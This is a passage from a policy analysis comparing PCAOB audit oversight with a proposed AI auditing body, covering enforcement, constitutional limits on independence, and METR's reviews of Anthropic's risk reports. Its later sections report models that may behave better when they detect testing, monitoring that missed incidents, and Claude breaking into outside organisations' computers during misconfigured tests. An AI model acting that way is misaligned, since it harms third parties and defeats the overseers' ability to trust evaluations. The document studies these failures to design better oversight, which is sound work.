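POGO calculates that the board could have fined the firms more than $1.6 billion, but this assumes a heavy fine for every flawed audit. Inspections exist largely to make firms correct their work, and a team that tested too few transactions may not deserve a penalty. The total also leaves out cases the SEC brought itself. Still, the board acted on fewer than 3% of the flawed audits, and it is hard to believe that so few involved serious negligence.

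The public can't easily judge the cases the board did not bring or those it lost. Its contested proceedings stay secret unless they end in a disciplinary order. A firm that expects to lose has a reason to prolong the case, because its clients won't hear of the charges until it ends.

Penalties rose after Erica Williams became the board's chair in 2022, totalling about $11 million that year and $20 million in 2023. In April 2024 the board fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, then its largest penalty, because hundreds of employees had cheated on training exams. The higher penalties only partly address POGO's complaint, because this fine was for cheating on exams rather than for defective audits.

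Christina Ho, the former board member who wrote for the Cato Institute, objects that the board spent too much effort on trivial cases. About 27% of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor violations, such as filing forms late. These orders brought in only 6% of the penalties, so the board did not treat minor violations as seriously as major ones, but each case still took staff time. The board could have brought fewer minor cases, as Ho wants, and also taken more action against the largest firms, as POGO wants.

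Fines were rare, so some other pressure must explain why auditors responded to inspections. DeFond and Lennox point to interviews in which auditors said a bad inspection hurt their pay and chances of promotion. An AI overseer could not count on the same effect at a small nonprofit evaluator, which may have no partnership for staff to join.

### Higher fees and checklists

DeFond and Lennox found that audit fees rose after inspectors reported more problems with a firm's audits of internal controls, though the increase was statistically significant only at firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. They interpret the increase as a sign that auditors were doing more work. The higher fees could easily cost companies more than the levy. A 3% rise in the Big Four's 2018 fees would have come to about $400 million, roughly the PCAOB's budget for 2025.

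The usefulness of the additional work is disputed. Auditors told researchers that many of the deficiencies inspectors cited were differences of professional judgment, and that inspectors lacked the expertise to find the problems that mattered. The PCAOB replied that it cites auditors only for failing to obtain enough evidence, and does not penalise reasonable judgments. In 2004 its inspectors averaged 12 years' experience in accounting practice, but peer reviewers were still working as auditors and had more current knowledge.

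Ho complains that inspectors reward "check-the-box" auditing, in which a team proves that it followed each procedure whether or not the procedure helped. As evidence, Ho notes that restatements declined over the past decade while deficiency rates rose. This is a fair objection to treating the deficiency rate as a measure of wrong accounts. But restatements might have declined because inspections made auditors more careful, while deficiency rates rose because inspectors looked harder. The deficiency rate among all firms the PCAOB inspected rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

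Auditors can also work harder on audits they expect to be inspected. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied the often predictable inspections that audit firms carry out on their own teams. Teams worked harder on the audits that inspectors later chose, then returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating. After a bad rating, they put more effort into later audits of the same client. An overseer that wants careful work on every audit should therefore make its choices hard to predict and sometimes inspect an auditor again soon after a good result.

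Ho proposes that the PCAOB inspect each firm's quality controls first, then inspect fewer individual audits if it finds those controls effective. The savings could be large, since the board inspected 930 audits at 232 firms in 2024. The board is considering a similar change. In May 2026 it set up an Inspections Modernization Council of outside experts, who discussed an approach "informed" by quality controls at their summer meetings (PCAOB 2026).

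A firm with good procedures can still do bad audits. Peer reviewers also concentrated on quality controls, and they gave Arthur Andersen a clean report while its audit of Enron was failing. If the PCAOB does cut the number of audits it inspects, it could guard against that mistake by choosing more of those it still inspects at random, including at firms whose controls look excellent.

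## The body's independence from government

The PCAOB's new interest in quality controls came from a new board, most of whose members the SEC appointed in January 2026. Congress freed the PCAOB from financial dependence on audit firms, but politicians can still put pressure on it because the SEC appoints its board members, can dismiss them and approves its budget, and Congress can abolish it.

An AI auditing body would face the same pressures, and constitutional law limits how much Congress could shield it from them. The president must be able to control officials who exercise the government's executive power, and Congress may not give that power to private parties the government doesn't control.

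### How the PCAOB's members lost their protection

Congress set up the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation, which let the board pay far more than the civil service does. Congress also gave board members unusually strong job security. The SEC could remove a member only after a hearing. The only grounds were wilfully breaking the securities laws or the board's rules, wilfully abusing the office, or failing without good reason to enforce the rules, so a member could not be removed for cheating on taxes, for example.

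Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, challenged this arrangement in court after PCAOB inspectors criticised its audits and the board opened an investigation. The Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit the firm belonged to, joined the lawsuit. Both sides accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever the law called it. They also assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for serious failings. So a president who thought a board member was neglecting the job could not dismiss that member, or the commissioners for refusing to do so.

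The Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) held, five to four, that combining these two layers of protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that voters could not hold a president responsible for a board the president could not control. The government argued that the SEC already controlled the board's budget, rules and penalties. The majority thought that cutting the whole board's budget was a poor way to supervise one member, and noted that the SEC could not effectively start, stop or change an individual investigation.

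The Court left the PCAOB and its powers in place and struck down only the board members' protection from dismissal, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. In 2021, under a chairman chosen by President Biden, the SEC used this power to remove the board's chair, William Duhnke.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee advanced a measure to abolish the board. According to The Accountant, a trade magazine, the draft gave the SEC a year to take over the board's work and let it offer PCAOB staff jobs at the same pay as its own best-paid employees in similar roles. The measure was part of a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority but may contain only provisions that are mainly about money. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on that rule, struck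 the measure out. The board therefore survived because of a procedural rule, without a vote in its favour.

In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins. George Botic, who had worked at the PCAOB since 2003, became acting chair. That December Botic told an accountants' conference that investors would be worse off without the board's inspections and standards.

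On 22 January 2026 the SEC approved the cuts to the board's budget and its members' pay. According to the SEC, its chief accountant called the result progress and said that reassessing the board's plans, operations and budget remained a priority. Eight days later the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members (SEC, 2026). Botic kept a seat, although some accounts say the entire board was replaced. One new member, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office. Another, Kyle Hauptman, chaired the federal regulator of credit unions and did not join until 10 August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*).

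The new board soon began to change course. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026), in April it asked for public comment on its priorities, including inspections, and Logothetis told staff to seek views on which parts of the previous board's quality control standard were unnecessary. In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). The SEC has also set up a group in its enforcement division to coordinate cases with the board, according to Soyoung Ho's *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*.

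Most recently, in November, the board approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The budget is about 12% below the 2025 budget and needs the SEC's approval.

### Accountability or interference

Supporters of these changes believe they let elected government regain control of a body that had too little supervision. Christina Ho, who left the board in January, argues in the Cato Institute article that the PCAOB's structure made this problem worse. Its chair is also its chief executive, and only the chair can call a meeting, so other members had little power to restrain Erica Williams when she was chair. If Congress moved the work into the SEC, the ordinary laws on agency rulemaking would apply.

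Critics such as Allison Henry of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants argue that politics is replacing expert supervision. In *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Henry counts three leadership overhauls in less than ten years and argues that each brings new priorities, which makes it hard for audit firms to plan their investments. The number of US firms registered with the board fell by about 25% between 2021 and December 2025. Henry links the fall to this instability, but stricter rules and heavier enforcement could explain it just as well.

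Henry shares Ho's objections to check-the-box rules and minor cases but reaches a different conclusion. Ho wants politicians to have enough control to correct such a board, while Henry wants a structure that would prevent the next sharp swing in either direction.

A new government is entitled to change an overseer's general priorities, and reversing part of a 40% budget increase is hard to call an abuse. The danger is that the same power could also influence individual cases. A board member deciding whether to charge a large audit firm knows that the SEC can dismiss any member without giving a reason. There is no public evidence that the SEC used its power to influence a case in 2025 or 2026.

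The temptation to interfere would be stronger in AI because there are few developers and the government has strong feelings about some of them. The Trump administration has already fought with Anthropic and made it disable a model. A president who could dismiss an AI overseer's board could press the overseer to ignore an unmonitored cluster at a friendly developer, or to search unusually hard for one at a developer that had criticised the government.

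### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the choice of a supervisor

Congress used to protect regulators by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for cause. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that option for agencies that enforce the law. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on.

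The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them itself, and sues them in court. The majority added that independent agencies had never escaped politics, since officials whom the president cannot dismiss tend to answer to Congress instead. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them.

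The SEC has similar powers, so the reasoning almost certainly applies to its commissioners. A president can therefore remove PCAOB board members indirectly, by dismissing SEC commissioners who refuse to do so.

Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervisor for an AI SRO over another, which leaves expertise and suitability for the work as the grounds for choosing. Thomas compares the candidates without ranking all of them, but clearly prefers CAISI.

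| Possible supervisor | Main advantage | Thomas's objection |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Already tests advanced models | Commerce tends to favour industry |
| SEC | Unmatched experience of supervising SROs | Lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats |
| A new agency | A fresh start | Hardest to get through Congress, and could take years to set up |
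| FTC or Federal Communications Commission | Existing regulators | Political baggage and entrenched cultures |
| Energy Department | Existing department | No regulatory culture, and would see everything in terms of energy |
| Treasury | Existing department | Little related technical work |
| A committee of several agencies | Brings agencies together | Cumbersome in practice |

The objection to the SEC is serious because a supervisor that hears appeals must make some technical judgments itself. If Developer A argued that its unmonitored cluster was harmless, the SEC would have to decide whether a model running there could break into outside computers. It could borrow specialists from CAISI, but they would then make much of the decision. The SEC's record with the PCAOB is a second objection, though after *Slaughter* any supervisor's priorities might change as sharply with the party in power.

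CAISI has never supervised an SRO, and it lost two leaders within a few months in 2026. Thomas would move CAISI's testing of frontier models out of the government's standards institute, leave the standards work there, and make the testing operation the core of the new supervisor. That makes sense for approving technical rules, but Congress could have disciplinary appeals bypass the supervisor and go to the ordinary federal courts, whose judges have life tenure, or to a new specialised court like the Tax Court. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of such a specialised court from dismissal.

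### The limit on private bodies

If every government supervisor is political, lawmakers might want to give a private body as much power as possible. The private nondelegation doctrine limits this by allowing a private body to help a government agency regulate only if the agency keeps real control. Courts have not agreed on how much control is enough, including in a long dispute over horse racing.

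In 2020 Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under FTC supervision. Horse owners' groups sued. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the Authority's rulemaking was not subordinate to the FTC, which could check the rules against the statute but could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC cancel, change or add to the rules.

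In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that this had fixed the rulemaking but held that the Authority's power to enforce the rules was still unconstitutional. In June 2025, after a decision in a related case, the Supreme Court told it and two other appeals courts to reconsider their rulings. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, upheld the law on 17 December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit again ruled against the Authority's enforcement powers on 11 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again. The law remained in effect, though an injunction blocked the Authority's enforcement in Louisiana. By July the dispute seemed to be heading back to the Supreme Court, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races*.

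The Fifth Circuit objected that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines without the FTC's permission, as Daily Racing Form reported. The Sixth Circuit had reasoned earlier that the FTC could control enforcement by rewriting the rules that govern it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2010, when it called general rulemaking a poor way to manage the PCAOB's affairs. But that case concerned the president's control over government officers, so it does not settle how closely an agency must supervise a private body.

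Thomas's design deals with the rulemaking problem, since no SRO rule would take effect until the supervisor approved it. Its enforcement process is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the SRO could start an investigation and impose a lighter penalty without the supervisor's prior approval. A developer who challenged this in the Fifth Circuit might well win. The simplest fix would be to require the supervisor to approve each formal investigation and penalty in advance, but this would slow the SRO down and give a political supervisor a say in every case.

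The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem, because only government officials can order a developer to stop. But those officials, including the one who licenses the verifiers, answer to the president.

### Whether a private board would be out of the president's reach

Thomas would rely on the SRO's board for independence, arguing that a private nonprofit's board is "beyond presidential removal power". Only the board could remove its members, and their staggered terms would last more than four years so that membership would not turn over with each new president.

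A body can be a private nonprofit on paper and still count as part of the government, as the PCAOB does. In *Lebron* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because a special law had created it for government purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's whole board. Thomas's board would mostly choose its own members, and the supervisor would have only a veto, so it would probably count as private under this test. According to 600 Camp's *Off to the Races*, the Fifth Circuit used *Lebron* in 2024 to decide that the constitutional rules on appointing officers did not apply to the racing Authority's directors. That decision is the best support for Thomas's claim, although the Supreme Court set it aside a year later.

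The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the Fifth Circuit applied the wrong test. On this view, people who hold a continuing post and exercise significant federal authority are government officers even if their employer is private, because otherwise Congress could avoid any constitutional limit by setting up a corporation. If the courts agreed, the appointments to Thomas's board would be invalid, because no president, department head or court would have made them. Congress could not name the first independent governors in the statute, as Thomas suggests it might, because Congress may not appoint officers. After *Slaughter*, a rule that only the board could remove its members would almost certainly fail too.

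*Slaughter* leaves this dispute open. The majority acknowledged that some bodies chartered by Congress have no executive power, and gave as examples the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, neither of which regulates an industry. An SRO that uses its tests to decide whether a company may release a model is much more like the FTC.

Giving the board sole power to remove its members also protects them more than the law protects directors of existing SROs. The SEC can remove directors of the private bodies that regulate stock exchanges and brokers, using procedures similar to those that once protected the PCAOB's members. Without a similar power, Thomas's supervisor could punish the SRO for ignoring unmonitored clusters but could not remove the governors responsible. A court looking for real government control might count that against the design.

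A safer rule would let the supervisor remove a governor for wilful lawbreaking, abuse of office or refusal to enforce the rules, after a hearing and subject to court review. The Supreme Court objected to such a standard in 2010, but only for government officers, and left open whether it would suit private bodies.

Even if the courts accepted the board as private, its members' job security would not protect their decisions. Suppose the SRO orders Developer A to monitor its missing cluster, A appeals, and the White House tells the supervisor to side with A. The governors would keep their seats and could publicly object, but A could leave the cluster unmonitored. Thomas would limit the supervisor's power to rewrite rules by requiring a reasoned explanation and allowing judicial review. Appeals need similar safeguards, but Developer A would have no reason to challenge a ruling in its favour,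 so the law would have to give the SRO the right to contest the supervisor's rulings in court.

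## How AI auditing differs from financial auditing

A court hearing the dispute over Developer A's missing cluster would have no agreed way to measure how dangerous the gap was. Accountants also disagree, for instance about what a struggling subsidiary is worth, but they have written standards for when a company may record a sale and what evidence an auditor must collect. The PCAOB also oversees audits of thousands of companies, and their accounts are rarely state secrets. Some lessons from the PCAOB's history apply even more strongly to AI, but others depend on conditions that AI lacks.

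### No agreed measure of safety

In July 2025 two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, rated the leading AI companies on how well they had prepared for catastrophic risks. Anthropic came first in both ratings, with a C+ in one and 35 out of 100 in the other, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). That both groups ranked the same company first suggests they were measuring something real, but nobody can convert one grade into the other or say what score would be good enough.

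Tests of the models themselves are also fragile. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that results can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended. A test can also reward the wrong behavior. For example, a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing every question about suicide, including those from people who need help.

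PCAOB inspectors can fault a financial auditor for collecting too little evidence because the standards give some idea of how much is enough. AI auditing has no such standard yet, so an auditor accused of shallow work could reply that nobody had said how deep to go. This weakens the case for punishing AI auditors over their conclusions. Until a standard exists, an overseer's discipline will be easier to defend when it punishes things that anyone can verify, such as reporting a test that never took place. The lack of standards also strengthens the case for keeping developers out of standard-setting, since whoever writes the first standards will have unusual freedom.

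### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best test case so far is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026). It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on three main claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm unnoticed. The second is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The third is that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a misalignment were already known or appeared only in certain situations. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe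 if the misalignment were hidden and pervasive.

The second support combines four lines of evidence, each of which Anthropic rates as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but not if several of them share the same flaw. One possible shared flaw is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of the August report. It could undermine both the tests of the current models and the reassuring experience with previous models, which presumably went through similar tests.

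The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any passage, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. Alignment training and safeguards persuaded them much less. Relying on limited capabilities is uncomfortable because, unlike the other two reasons, this one weakens with each new model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

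The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could read METR's review unredacted but could not check one of its most important points. An auditing body should insist that auditors see everything relevant and require them to say publicly whether the withheld material made them more or less confident.

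METR endorsed a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it. A financial auditor in the same position could not have given a clean opinion. Both of METR's judgments are useful, but a regulator or customer could easily quote the endorsement and ignore the criticism. An AI audit report should therefore state separately whether the auditor believes the claim and whether the developer's evidence establishes it.

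METR had split its verdict in this way before. In February Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic's judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and would probably have disagreed with the company if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

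In the March review, METR (2026) was likewise somewhat reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. There is no such evidence for a model that only its developer uses, and the most capable model covered by the August report had not been released.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In METR's reviews, experts read a company's argument, found the evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion anyway, partly on their own judgment. This gives some support to David Sacks's dismissal of outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is not about audits, but it expresses a related suspicion of precise-sounding claims about catastrophic risk and recommends examining how a catastrophe could actually happen.

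Some of an AI auditor's claims are much harder to check than others. An estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 1% is hard to check because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare it with. But if an auditor reports that nobody monitors a particular cluster, a second auditor could confirm it in an afternoon. The FRONTIER Act's main test is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is unfortunately closer to the estimate than to the report about the cluster.

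Getting rid of outside assessors would not improve the science either. Developers would still assess themselves, using the same immature tests and with a stronger interest in the results. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing already happens inside the companies. A better response to Sacks is to make auditors publish their methods and margins of error wherever security allows, so that others can repeat the work and find mistakes.

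### Certifying processes instead of models

Nguyen and colleagues think the science is too immature to certify that a particular model is safe. They want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead, and to state plainly that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. An auditor can check whether a developer inspects every new cluster before using it, even if nobody can say how dangerous the model on that cluster is. A good process also remains useful after the model changes. METR (2026) reached a compatible view after assessing four companies in early 2026. It considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at release.

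One objection to process audits is that they turn into paperwork, as Arthur Andersen's clean peer review suggests. A developer could have a signed form for every computing cluster even if its monitoring software missed most of what mattered.

A developer acting in good faith can still miss incidents in its own records, as Anthropic did. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for cases in which a model had broken into outside computers during a test, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. The company discovered those records in August while gathering material for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had a search procedure and followed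 it would probably have passed the first search.

I would not trust either kind of audit alone, but combining them looks feasible. The auditor could certify the monitoring process only after testing what it catches, for example by hiding harmless simulated attacks in the logs and counting how many the software flags. This would give the auditor a detection rate without requiring anyone to measure safety as a whole. The fourth incident also supports routine inspection a little, since the company found something it had overlooked merely because it might have to hand over records.

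### Systems that change between audits

A financial audit mostly covers a year that has ended, so the sales figures it checks don't change during the audit. The August risk report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later, when the company already had newer models. In one sample, the PCAOB's reports on foreign auditors took more than two years to appear. A delay that long would make an AI inspection report nearly useless.

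The models are also changing faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as quickly as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*), though the range was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times (quoted by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At the estimated pace, an annual audit designed for last year's models would miss about twice as much progress between audits.

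This strengthens the case for findings that lapse when their assumptions fail, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, and for visits at unpredictable times. It also complicates any rule with a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not be sure even with extensive internal data. A law that imposes extra duties at a threshold should specify what happens when a model has plausibly crossed it. The safer rule is to apply the duties until the developer shows that the model has not crossed the threshold.

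### Findings that may be state secrets

An AI inspection might reveal that a model can help design a weapon, or how to get past its safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

The proposal calls for defining three tiers of disclosure before the first secret finding: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. It warns that national security designations expand when nobody defines them. A small group with security clearances would use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

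Secrecy weakens the rules on publication and open hearings, and makes the public rating more important. Audit clients largely ignored PCAOB reports that lacked an overall grade, and AI customers who cannot see the findings will have even less information. Redactions can also remove important evidence from a report. In a passage thezvi quotes from its November work, METR states that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Anthropic made those redactions under its contract with METR. An auditing body should decide for itself what is too dangerous to publish, and treat a company's commercial secrets as a separate and weaker reason for withholding information.

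Security clearances also give the government a quiet way to influence cases. The executive branch grants them, so a president who could not dismiss a tribunal member could still keep that member from seeing the evidence. The law could require the government to clear members before they start work, and to give reasons to a court if it later withdraws a clearance.

Nguyen and colleagues also want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan will hesitate to accept the rulings of an American body funded by industry. These members might be unable to read the classified tier, but they could still vote on standards and public ratings.

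### Harm to people who never chose the developer

Investors rely on a company's accounts when they buy its shares, and they can sell if they stop trusting the auditor. Anthropic describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude broke into the computers of organisations that had no such choice. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

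Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for making membership compulsory and for giving the people affected a right to complain to the body and learn its decision.

The incidents also suggest that an overseer should require AI auditors to show that they can contain a model before they test it, and to carry insurance in case they fail. Accounting never needed this rule because reviewing a client's accounts does not put the money at risk. An AI auditor's tests can cause damage, especially since some run with the usual safeguards switched off. Ryan reports that Anthropic has strengthened its testing environments and paused many of the tests that give models internet access.

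### Six developers and a small pool of experts

Six developers would fund an AI auditing body, compared with thousands of payers in accounting. A single developer's objection to paying would therefore matter more, which makes a legal duty to pay and a financial reserve more important in AI than they were in accounting. Having so few developers also makes it harder to assign auditors at random or cap an auditor's revenue from a single client.

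Having few audits to inspect also makes it hard to tell whether the overseer works. PCAOB inspectors examine hundreds of audits a year, enough to notice a trend. If an AI overseer inspected one audit at each of six developers, a single extra failure would raise the deficiency rate by 17 percentage points. Researchers could not repeat the studies that compared inspected auditors with uninspected ones. The overseer would have to publish detailed accounts of individual cases, and lawmakers would have to judge it largely on those.

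Expertise is scarce in a different way, because so much of it sits inside the companies being audited. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots while at OpenAI, left in 2021, and was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026. He still advises CAISI, leads a research nonprofit, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He takes the risks seriously, putting the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast as they can, but almost any sensible definition of a professional tie would bar him from voting on a case against OpenAI.

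Suppose 40 people in the country can judge whether a monitoring system works, and 30 of them have a current tie to one of the six developers, five to each. Recusing only those tied to the accused developer leaves 35. Categorical exclusion, which bars anyone with a current tie to any developer, leaves ten, and if half of those lack a security clearance or don't want the job, five remain. That is just enough for a tribunal that needs two technical members and two alternates, but plainly too few for an inspectorate of 150 engineers. The shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to apply categorical exclusion to votes but not to inspections.

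The shortage may ease if evaluation becomes a profession with stable careers, as Nguyen and colleagues propose. They also want to recruit students through scholarships that require years of service in return, as intelligence agencies do. That will take years, and in the meantime companies could lend engineers to build shared testing tools.

In a small field, auditors can also have personal ties to the people they audit, which accounting rules would cover but a rule limited to jobs and money would not. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges argues that METR would probably fail such a test. Gyges also objects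 that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The objection about authority is correct. The objection about independence is harder to assess, because METR published a harsh judgment of a report even though the report's author could have blocked that judgment. But outsiders can't know whether an auditor without personal ties would have been harsher, which is why accountants regulate the appearance of independence as well as conduct. Banning friendships would disqualify much of the AI field, so an AI auditing body could instead make auditors disclose close friendships and shared offices, and disqualify anyone with a family, household or romantic tie to the staff whose work is under review.
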